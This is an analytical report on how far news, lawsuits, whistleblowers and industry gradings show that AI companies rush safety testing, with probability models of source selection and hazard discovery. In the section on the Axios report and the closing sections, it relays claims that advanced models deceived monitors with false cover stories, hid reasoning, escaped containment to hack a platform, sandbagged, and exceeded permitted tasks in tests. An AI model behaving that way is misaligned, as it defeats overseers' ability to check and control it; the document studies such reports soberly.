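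Even a ruling on the merits would probably have left the safety questions open. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate over AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. When Musk's team asked to put more questions on the subject, she raised the prospect of holding them in contempt (Lopatto and Field, 2026). David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 Turbo. But his answers assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, Piedmont Exedra reported. He said that a board could not accept a skipped review followed by a false excuse, even if the model turned out to be safe.

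Of these claims, the use of GPT-4 in India has the strongest support, because Microsoft admitted it after first denying it. Sworn statements support the claims that the India tests lacked approval and that legal clearance was falsely claimed, and a message written at the time also supports the second. But no court made a finding on either. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board did nothing after learning of the India tests still rests on his word. Nobody at the trial tried to establish whether GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, or whether a proper review would have found anything.

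### More than two dozen sources in November 2026

A much more alarming report based on anonymous sources appeared six months after the verdict. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Such sources are well placed to report what their colleagues think, but they may not have tested the models themselves.

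Mills' sources said that internal tests had exposed serious problems that researchers didn't know how to fix. If they are right, more time for testing would not be enough to make the models safe. The report is mainly about these problems rather than rushed testing, so it bears more directly on danger than the stories about GPT-4o and o3 did. It therefore matters a good deal which of its claims describe something that people saw.

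| Claim in the Axios report | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Observation |
| Models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | Observation, without details of the tests |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or give false "cover stories" to satisfy monitors | Observation, with some interpretation of why they do it |
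| Staff are debating whether to stop releasing or even training new models | Observation about people's opinions |
| Executives are out of touch with the severity of the risks | Judgement |
| Models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them | Prediction |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Fear |

Public events support some of the observations. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The company therefore has stronger models than it sells. Mills also wrote that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That makes the claim about containment easier to believe, though one breach can't show how often models escape control or whether better containment would have stopped them.

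The claim about hidden reasoning most needs details. A model that writes down fewer steps before answering is harder to monitor, but it may simply need fewer steps. It would be much more worrying if a model wrote a false explanation to get past a monitor. The sources described both, but without transcripts or test results, outsiders can't tell how common the false explanations were. Anthropic and OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how often models wrote them and in which tests.

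The companies' replies did little to contradict the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to do more security work. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. When anonymous staff say much the same as a named executive, their anonymity is less of a reason to doubt them.

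The number of sources should count most as evidence that many employees are afraid. Two dozen people can hardly all be wrong that their colleagues are having this argument. They could all be wrong in their forecasts, because they work with the same models, read the same internal discussions and have no experience of machines smarter than people. The Associated Press's rule against anonymous opinion would exclude the forecasts and the judgement about executives from a news story. Readers needn't disregard such opinions entirely, since the people closest to a technology may well foresee its dangers first. But a forecast's credibility depends on the reasons for it, which a source can give just as well anonymously.

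## Which episodes reach the public and which do not

Even if every published report of rushed testing is accurate, the launches in the news could still be unlike the rest, because the public is more likely to hear about some launches than others. This selection effect casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from rushed testing to danger, that the reported launches resemble the others. Checking the published stories more carefully won't help, because the missing information is about launches that nobody wrote about.

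### Sixty possible sources

Any large company has some unhappy staff. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in May 2025, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay that the engineer Calvin French-Owen published that year, three weeks after leaving the company. If only 2% of them thought a given launch was rushed, a reporter would have more than 60 possible sources, and the Financial Times relied on eight for its story about o3.

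How much those eight sources reveal about opinion inside the company depends on how readily staff talk. Suppose one in five unhappy employees would speak to a reporter, and the reporter reaches everyone who would. If 2% of staff are unhappy, about 12 would talk, and the reporter has a 93% chance of finding at least eight. If half the staff are unhappy, about 300 would talk, and finding eight is practically certain. The likelihood ratio favouring widespread unhappiness is then 1/0.93, or about 1.07, so the eight sources are very weak evidence for it.

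If staff are frightened and only one in 20 of the unhappy ones would talk, the numbers change. With 2% of staff unhappy, the reporter could expect three sources and would have about a 1% chance of finding eight. With half unhappy, about 75 people would still talk. Finding eight sources is then about 100 times as likely if half the staff are unhappy as if 2% are, so those eight would be strong evidence that many people shared the complaint. Nobody has measured how willing OpenAI's staff are to talk, and their willingness has probably changed over time.

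The figure of 60 is also right only if anyone at the company could be a source. Most of OpenAI's staff had nothing to do with testing o3, and the newspaper described its sources as familiar with the tests. If 200 people were familiar with them, 2% would be four people, fewer than the eight sources in the story. Eight sources would mean that at least 4% held the view, which is still a small minority.

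### One story among many launches

A company that releases many models gives reporters many chances to find a bad launch. Let r be the share of launches that a company rushes, s the chance that a rushed launch leads to a news story, and n the number of launches. If launches are independent and no story is false, then:

chance of at least one story = 1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

Suppose a careful company rushes 10% of its launches, a careless one rushes 70%, and half of all rushed launches make the news.

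| Launches | Chance of a story, careful company | Chance of a story, careless company | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 35% | 7 |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 79% | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

A reader who hears only that a company rushed at least one of its last 50 launches learns almost nothing about its usual practice, because such a story would probably have appeared even if the company seldom rushed. The reader would learn a good deal about the company if they had picked one launch in advance and a story then appeared about that launch.

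This problem affects generalisations but doesn't affect claims about a particular launch. For example, GPT-4o had a single week of tests, however OpenAI's other launches went.

### Why dramatic stories get out

Some launches make better news stories than others. Reporters had a memorable detail in the invitations to GPT-4o's launch party, but few editors would print a story about testers finishing on schedule.

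People who leave a company unhappily are also more likely to criticise it than contented colleagues, and many people have left OpenAI unhappily. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the safety of human-level AI remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Two prominent former employees, Jan Leike and John Schulman, had joined Anthropic, a competitor. But French-Owen warned against assuming there was drama behind every departure. He attributed about 70% of the exits among OpenAI's leaders to the company's growth, which had drastically changed their jobs.

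Litigants such as Elon Musk and the state of California look for the worst episodes because they want to win. Campaigners now want more disclosures too. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* called for staff to object "loudly and clearly" and for investigative journalists to uncover what the public has a right to know. It argued that this works partly because companies fear losing employees who decide they are working for the bad guys. If the campaign succeeds, there will be more reports even if testing stays the same.

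Researchers can disclose how they chose the people they interviewed, which newspapers can seldom do as openly with anonymous sources. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies about the dangers of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledged the sample was not representative. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented.

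A famous company also attracts more reporters. French-Owen regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, lists 16 cases of anonymous disclosure to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. The cases cover many subjects besides testing, and AIWI chose them from more than 70 it reviewed. OpenAI might lead the list because it behaves worse, employs more people or has more journalists following it.

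### A leaver with no safety complaint

French-Owen is a useful witness because he did not leave over safety. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading OpenAI's online critics. He described many people building safety systems, with more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. He said that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. If he is right, outsiders probably underestimate how much safety work the company does.

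He did not describe the safety tests on any model, though, and a company can have many safety staff and still give them too little time. He did describe the hurried launch of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which he helped build. It went from its first lines of code to release in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. He presented this as a remarkable achievement, but an unhappy colleague could have used the same facts to accuse the company of recklessness. The facts support the claim that OpenAI worked very fast in 2025, but they concern engineering, so they can't show that anyone cut short a safety test.

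French-Owen also had reasons to be generous, since he was proud of Codex and thought he might go back to OpenAI one day. Most contented employees never publish anything, and he wrote his account partly because few first-hand descriptions existed. He called it a "little window" into a big place.

### Why some complaints stay private

Several things also keep true complaints out of the news. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, these terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. If the first figure is right, the terms had bound about half as many people as OpenAI employed in May 2024. Many of the 500 may have had nothing critical to say, but former staff no longer had a job to lose and might otherwise have spoken most freely.

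Dropping the non-disparagement terms let staff criticize the company, but confidentiality agreements still barred them from revealing private facts. Confidentiality may well matter more for reports about testing, because such agreements cover facts like the dates of a test and the number of people who ran it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies objected to both kinds of restriction in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If no adequate process existed, they wanted employees to be free to go public. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind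 was the only current employee to sign by name.

OpenAI's staff later became more outspoken, at least for a while. On 11 September 2026, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Within a month, the company fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

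OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It had been investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected them of passing information to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, so talking to outsiders was part of his job.

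Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence who is right. But the firings could frighten colleagues even if OpenAI had good grounds, because those colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong either. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has published a count of how many feel that way.

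Technology has made leaking riskier too. AIWI's list includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare these with news stories based on leaks and work out who had seen the information. A source who gives a reporter an exact date or quotes a document is easier to trace than one who calls the testing "reckless". Such searches could therefore leave readers with more opinions and fewer facts they can check.

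The law only partly protects whistleblowers. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California's main whistleblower statute protects workers who report violations of the law to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose a serious danger that breaks no law. California has passed SB 53, which AIWI called the first US state law to include protections for AI whistleblowers, but a comparable federal bill was still a proposal in April 2026. Company policies vary widely. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign to ask staff about internal reporting channels.

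Staff who don't go to the press may still complain to their managers or to each other. The public may never hear of a problem if managers fix it, and even if they don't, the complaint can circulate privately for a long time. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted another colleague, who said Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

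Even so, some people still talk to reporters. Mills found more than two dozen sources for her Axios story in November 2026, weeks after OpenAI fired the three researchers.

### What a fair count would need

To measure fairly how often a company rushes its tests, a researcher would list every model the company released in a year. For each one, the researcher would record whether anyone complained about the testing, whether the company published a full system card by the release date, and how long testers had. The list should also include cancelled releases, such as OpenAI's Astra 6.1, or it would omit cases in which a company's checks stopped a launch.

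There seems to be no public tally of this kind. A rough, incomplete count for OpenAI, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, includes at least eight launches, treating o3 and o4-mini as one. Two of the eight (25%), GPT-4o and o3, prompted the best-known reports. Adding the missing launches would lower that share, and finding lesser-known complaints would raise it. The rule about system cards also has to be applied carefully, because GPT-4o's card came out long after the model did.

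The number of launches also changes, as Mark Chen's memo about OpenAI's shorter release cycles suggests. If the company releases twice as many models and the press reports the same number of complaints, the share of launches with a reported complaint halves.

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, guessed that a later total of 1,386 was 8–10% of all staff at such companies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. This gives a rough share of staff who signed, which the newspaper stories lack, but it doesn't show how many think testing is rushed, because the petition did not mention rushed tests. Signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite thinking that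 deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

An anonymous survey would come closer. AIWI developed one with Coventry University and has invited staff at six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to take it. The survey asks about concerns and barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. But people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, and AIWI has said it will not compare companies.

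Even with a perfect list of launches, we would not know the chance that a rushed launch makes the news, which is the hardest number to find. Suppose that either the careful or the careless company from the earlier example has had 30 launches and two true stories of rushed testing, and we don't know which company it is. If half of all rushed launches make the news, the careful company would average 1.5 stories and the careless one 10.5, so exactly two stories would be about 840 times as likely from the careful company. If only one rushed launch in 20 makes the news, the averages fall to 0.15 and 1.05, and the same two stories would be about 21 times as likely from the careless company.

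Critics who say that fear keeps most complaints hidden assume something like the second case, while defenders who point to all the launches without a scandal assume the first. The exit agreements and the firings support the critics. French-Owen's experience of constant leaks supports the defenders, though product news may leak more easily than news about safety tests.

Routine disclosures avoid much of this problem because they appear whether or not anyone complains. In the testing times that miclchen collected, for example, METR had more time to test o3, the model in the Financial Times story, than to test o1-preview or GPT-4.5, whose launches attracted much less attention.

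## What it adds that similar complaints come from several companies

A complaint about one company may reflect a bad manager, a grudge or one unusually hectic launch. The same complaint from staff at several companies is harder to explain this way, because they have different managers and grudges. One can argue from this consistency that AI companies in general probably test their models too hastily.

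The argument works only if the complaints are independent and about the same thing. Both conditions are easier to check outside OpenAI, because much of the evidence about other companies consists of publication dates, model cards and the companies' own answers, none of which requires trusting an anonymous source.

On inspection the complaints are less alike than they sound. They cover at least four kinds of failing.

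| Failing | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late document | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The company was slow to disclose its tests | Whether it finished testing before release |
| Absent document | xAI, Grok 4 in July 2025 | Outsiders could not check the testing | Whether the company tested the model, and how well |
| Short test | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Testers had little time | Whether more time would have changed the result |
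| Skipped test | Z.ai, outside testing | The company went without a check | Whether the check would have found anything |

Short and skipped tests bear directly on the practice claim, but late and missing documents do so only indirectly. A company may publish late or never because it tested badly, or because it tested well and was slow to write up the results.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about its safety tests that day. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, accused it in *Google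 DeepMind's Broken Promises* of violating its commitments to assess a model's risks before deployment and to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments took part.

Google replied in early April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental". But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in the model's abilities in areas such as hacking.

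In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also received Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it said the institute got the model only after the release.

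That last admission matters more than the late card. By Google's own account, the government test started after the release, so it couldn't inform the decision to release. As for the card, Google may well have finished its own tests in March and taken a month to write them up, and neither pledge clearly set a deadline for publication. A strict deadline could even backfire if testers hurried to have the report ready on launch day. It's less clear whether the late government test broke the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google more clearly failed to explain who else was involved, since it took five months to name its testers.

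OpenAI had done something similar that February, when it published the safety report for Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### xAI's missing card and its new rules

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Researchers at two rivals objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked at a competitor, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Their employers stood to gain from the criticism, but in this case it hardly matters, because anyone could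 see that the card wasn't there.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August. As late as 29 August TIME still wrote that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI put it online after the date it bears.

Around the same time, xAI published a safety framework that required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. About a week later, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9% of the time, according to a coda to the LessWrong version of the post. In the model card, xAI argued that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that the result wasn't a serious concern because people would mostly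 use the model for coding.

Both sides could be right. If MASK has little to do with catastrophe, xAI's failure within days to meet its own limit is strong evidence about how seriously it took its rules, but very weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

xAI has since published more. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, was written to comply with California's new law on AI transparency. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers tests on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the card for Grok 4.5, though, xAI gives the document's primary purpose as describing what the model is good and bad at, so that users know where it is most useful.

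### Anthropic's weaker promise

The main charge against Anthropic is that it weakened a promise, not that it tested too briefly. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Under version 3.0, released in February 2026, it will only consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

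Anthropic has since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stop together under terms everyone can verify. There is a respectable case for this condition, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

Either way, the pledge governs what Anthropic does after tests find a danger, not whether testers had enough time to find one. The change also makes one version of the practice claim harder to prove, because once a company has withdrawn a promise, lowering its standards no longer breaks that promise.

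The Future of Life Institute also summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version. The summary lists no dates for the outside testing. Anthropic did not run human uplift trials, in which people attempt a dangerous task with and without the model's help, although it had run them for the previous model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have lacked time, or it may have judged the new model too similar to the old one to justify repeating an expensive study.

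### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta's record has improved. Its 2025 model card for Llama 4 drew criticism for being short and lacking detail. For its 2026 model, Muse Spark, it published a long safety report and used eight outside organisations for testing. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that these tests finished before staff began using the model widely. OpenAI said its own outside tests finished after its staff had begun doing so with its model.

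Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, and it released the model only with protections it judged sufficient. The model with more testing and disclosure had the more worrying result, so a reader who took thin documentation as a sign of danger would have worried about the wrong model.

Chinese developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests in the documents for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported a cybersecurity score for GLM-5 but presented it as a measure of skill, not risk. None of the three companies has published a safety framework.

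Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. It said it had commissioned no independent tests of its best public model before release, but had a safety team of more than ten technical staff and a policy of telling regulators if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai's own account is the clearest evidence of a skipped outside test at any of these companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, and we can't tell from an empty column in a table whether they test privately or show results to Chinese regulators.

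### What the gradings measure

Two organisations have compared the companies systematically. One of them, the nonprofit research group SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only the result of impossible standards.

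But these scores are for written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match what companies do. A company could score 54% and still give its testers only three days.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also looked at companies' practices. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The area closest to rushed testing is risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies ran on their leading models.

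| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Longest access for an outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Not stated |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Two to three weeks |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Not stated |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No outside tests |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | Not stated |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Not stated |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not stated |
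| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not stated |

The last column may be the most useful. OpenAI and Google both said that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, which is less than the 20 business days that the drafters of the European Union's code favoured. So OpenAI is not alone in having short outside tests, and this evidence comes from the companies themselves rather than from aggrieved staff. However, each company gave only one figure, for the longest access, so other testers may have had much less.

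The grades themselves need more caution. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some of its evidence was out of date. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, but the grading sheets used the November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a fuller one for Grok 4.20 in April. The reviewers also complained that almost no company gets an independent review of its tests, but they did so before METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and before OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators.

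The choice of graders matters too. Axios noted that several members of the panel, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have significant concerns about advanced AI. Less worried experts might have given the same evidence higher marks. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no tests for dangerous capabilities.

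### How independent the complaints are

The people who assess AI companies are a small, connected group. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, although its own panel did the scoring. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who co-wrote the December grading, was also a chapter lead for Bengio and colleagues, and Russell was one of their senior advisers. Henry Papadatos, another SaferAI author, co-wrote the paper in which Ziosi and colleagues called the adoption of system cards uneven. AIWI, the whistleblower group, supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. There is nothing sinister in these ties, but they mean that the same verdict in four documents does not count as four independent verdicts.

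News stories overlap as well. Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote Fortune's stories about Google's missing card, xAI's missing card and the British letter. Stories about one company also tend to list other companies' lapses. Nolan and Kahn mentioned OpenAI's Deep Research and Meta's Llama 4, and TIME mentioned Deep Research and Grok 4. Someone who reads all of these stories could easily count one lapse three times.

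Shared mistakes are a good sign of copying. On 29 August 2025, TIME and Fortune both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. In April, Fortune had printed the right month. The wrong date probably spread from one story to the other, or reached both from a common source. The institute based its grades partly on news reports, so the same story can be counted twice, once as news and again in a grade.

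Campaigners' choices also shape what gets reported. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere, but had focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters were nearby. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals.

For these reasons, complaints about four companies are weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. The overlap weakens the documentary evidence much less. Regardless of how many reporters copied each other, Google released its model card 22 days after the model, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests.

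Every company loses customers and prestige if a rival launches first, so each has the same motive to hurry. This makes the practice claim more believable everywhere, including at companies that nobody has complained about. But it also means that someone who already knows that OpenAI hurried should expect similar stories from its rivals, and should treat them as weaker evidence. Companies under the same pressure to ship can still behave differently. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

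The cases show that several companies have published too little about their safety testing, published it late or weakened their pledges. They give less support to the claim that companies across the industry rush their testing. The evidence that companies gave testers too little time is good for OpenAI, fair for Google and thin for the rest.

### Why agreement adds more to the practice claim than to the risk claim

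Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI companies in general test carelessly and a 50% chance that their models are dangerous. The reader also thinks a lapse at any one company is twice as likely if companies in general test carelessly. As in the earlier invented example, the link between careless testing and danger is weak, with a 55% chance of careless testing if the models are dangerous and 45% if they are harmless.

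| Evidence | Practice claim | Risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| A lapse at one company | 67% | 52% |
| Lapses at four companies, worth two independent ones | 80% | 53% |
| Lapses at four independent companies | 94% | 54% |

With more complaints, the practice claim gets closer to certain, but the risk claim stays under its 55% ceiling however many companies have lapses. A reader who thinks carelessness is stronger evidence of danger than that ceiling implies needs a reason other than more complaints.

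Similar complaints from several companies do strengthen the risk claim in one way. If only one company tests badly, only its models can slip through. But if each of nine careless companies independently had a 2% chance of releasing a model with a severe hazard that its tests missed, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. An industry-wide habit therefore deserves more concern than a lapse at one company. However, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 2%, which can't be learned from late model cards or complaints about deadlines. That figure would be close to zero for a company whose models are too weak to do serious damage.

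The index shows that a company's safety grade can be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. DeepSeek received an F, although it had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade. Anthropic received the highest grade, although it had built Mythos, which the institute credits with finding thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. A danger ranking based on these grades would have listed Anthropic as the least dangerous company.

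## How testing time affects what testers find

The third premise of the argument from rushed testing to danger is that shorter or less careful testing misses more hazards. Few people would deny that testers find more in a month than in a day. It is harder to say how much more they find, and whether the extra time would reveal the hazards that people most worry about.

### A simple model of discovery

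Software engineers face the same problem whenever they have to decide when to stop looking for bugs. In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the simplest models of it. They assumed that testers find new faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden, so discoveries come quickly at first and slow down as the faults run out. If a is the number of faults that testing would eventually reveal, m the number that testers can expect to have found after effort t, and b the detection rate, then:

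dm/dt = b(a − m)

Starting from m = 0, the solution is m = a(1 − e^(−bt)). Dividing by a gives the share of faults found:

share found after effort t = 1 − e^(−bt)

Suppose testers find half of an AI model's hazards in four weeks. Then e^(−4b) = 1/2, so b is about 0.173 per week. Testers would find 1 − e^(−0.173), or about 16%, of the hazards in one week and about 99% in six months. A company that cut its testing from six months to a week would miss about 84 of every 100 hazards instead of about one.

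Suppose automation lets testers do as much in one week as they used to do in ten. They would then find about 82% of the hazards in a week, which recovers most of the loss. To match the six months, they would have to do as much in one week as they used to do in 26.

The four-week figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Testing effort | Half surface in 1 week | Half surface in 4 weeks | Half surface in 26 weeks |
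|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 3 weeks | 88% | 41% | 8% |
| 10 weeks | almost 100% | 82% | 23% |
| 26 weeks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

A company that stops testing after three weeks misses few hazards if they surface quickly, but if they surface slowly, even six months of testing can leave half of them undiscovered. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly hazards surface in AI models, so a reader who learns that testers had one week can't work out what share of the hazards they missed.

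### Hazards that don't fit the model

Goel and Okumoto's model treats every fault as equally easy to find. Real hazards vary in how hard they are to find, which can make testing look more complete than it is. Suppose nine hazards in ten are easy, so that half of them surface within a week, and the tenth has only a 50% chance of surfacing within a year. After four weeks, testers would have found about 94% of the easy hazards and would be finding almost nothing new. They might reasonably conclude that they were nearly done, but they would have only a 5% chance of having found the hard one. Another six weeks would raise that chance to about 12%.

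Some hazards can't be detected until someone invents a method for finding them. For these, b is zero, and repeating the existing tests won't help. More time can still help if testers use it to develop better methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how the institute spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work in cybersecurity tests. The same underlying model then did better than it had with the institute's previous best software. A team that had to report after one week would have underestimated what the model could do.

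Testers can also miss misbehaviour because it is rare. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that after n clean runs, testers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, and found none. The rate is therefore probably below about one in 900, though a rate just under that would still mean about 1,000 cases in a million runs. This estimate assumes that the monitor would have caught every case, and the institute conceded that models might be underperforming in ways its monitors can't detect.

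Short tests can be quite good at finding more frequent misbehaviour. In 2026 the institute reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests on seven models and found that AI agents had gone beyond their permitted tasks in ten of them (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). If every run had the same 8% chance of this, a tester who read 20 runs would have had an 82% chance of seeing at least one case. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester who read all 122 would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, so the 8% isn't an estimate of how often agents exceed their permitted tasks in ordinary use.

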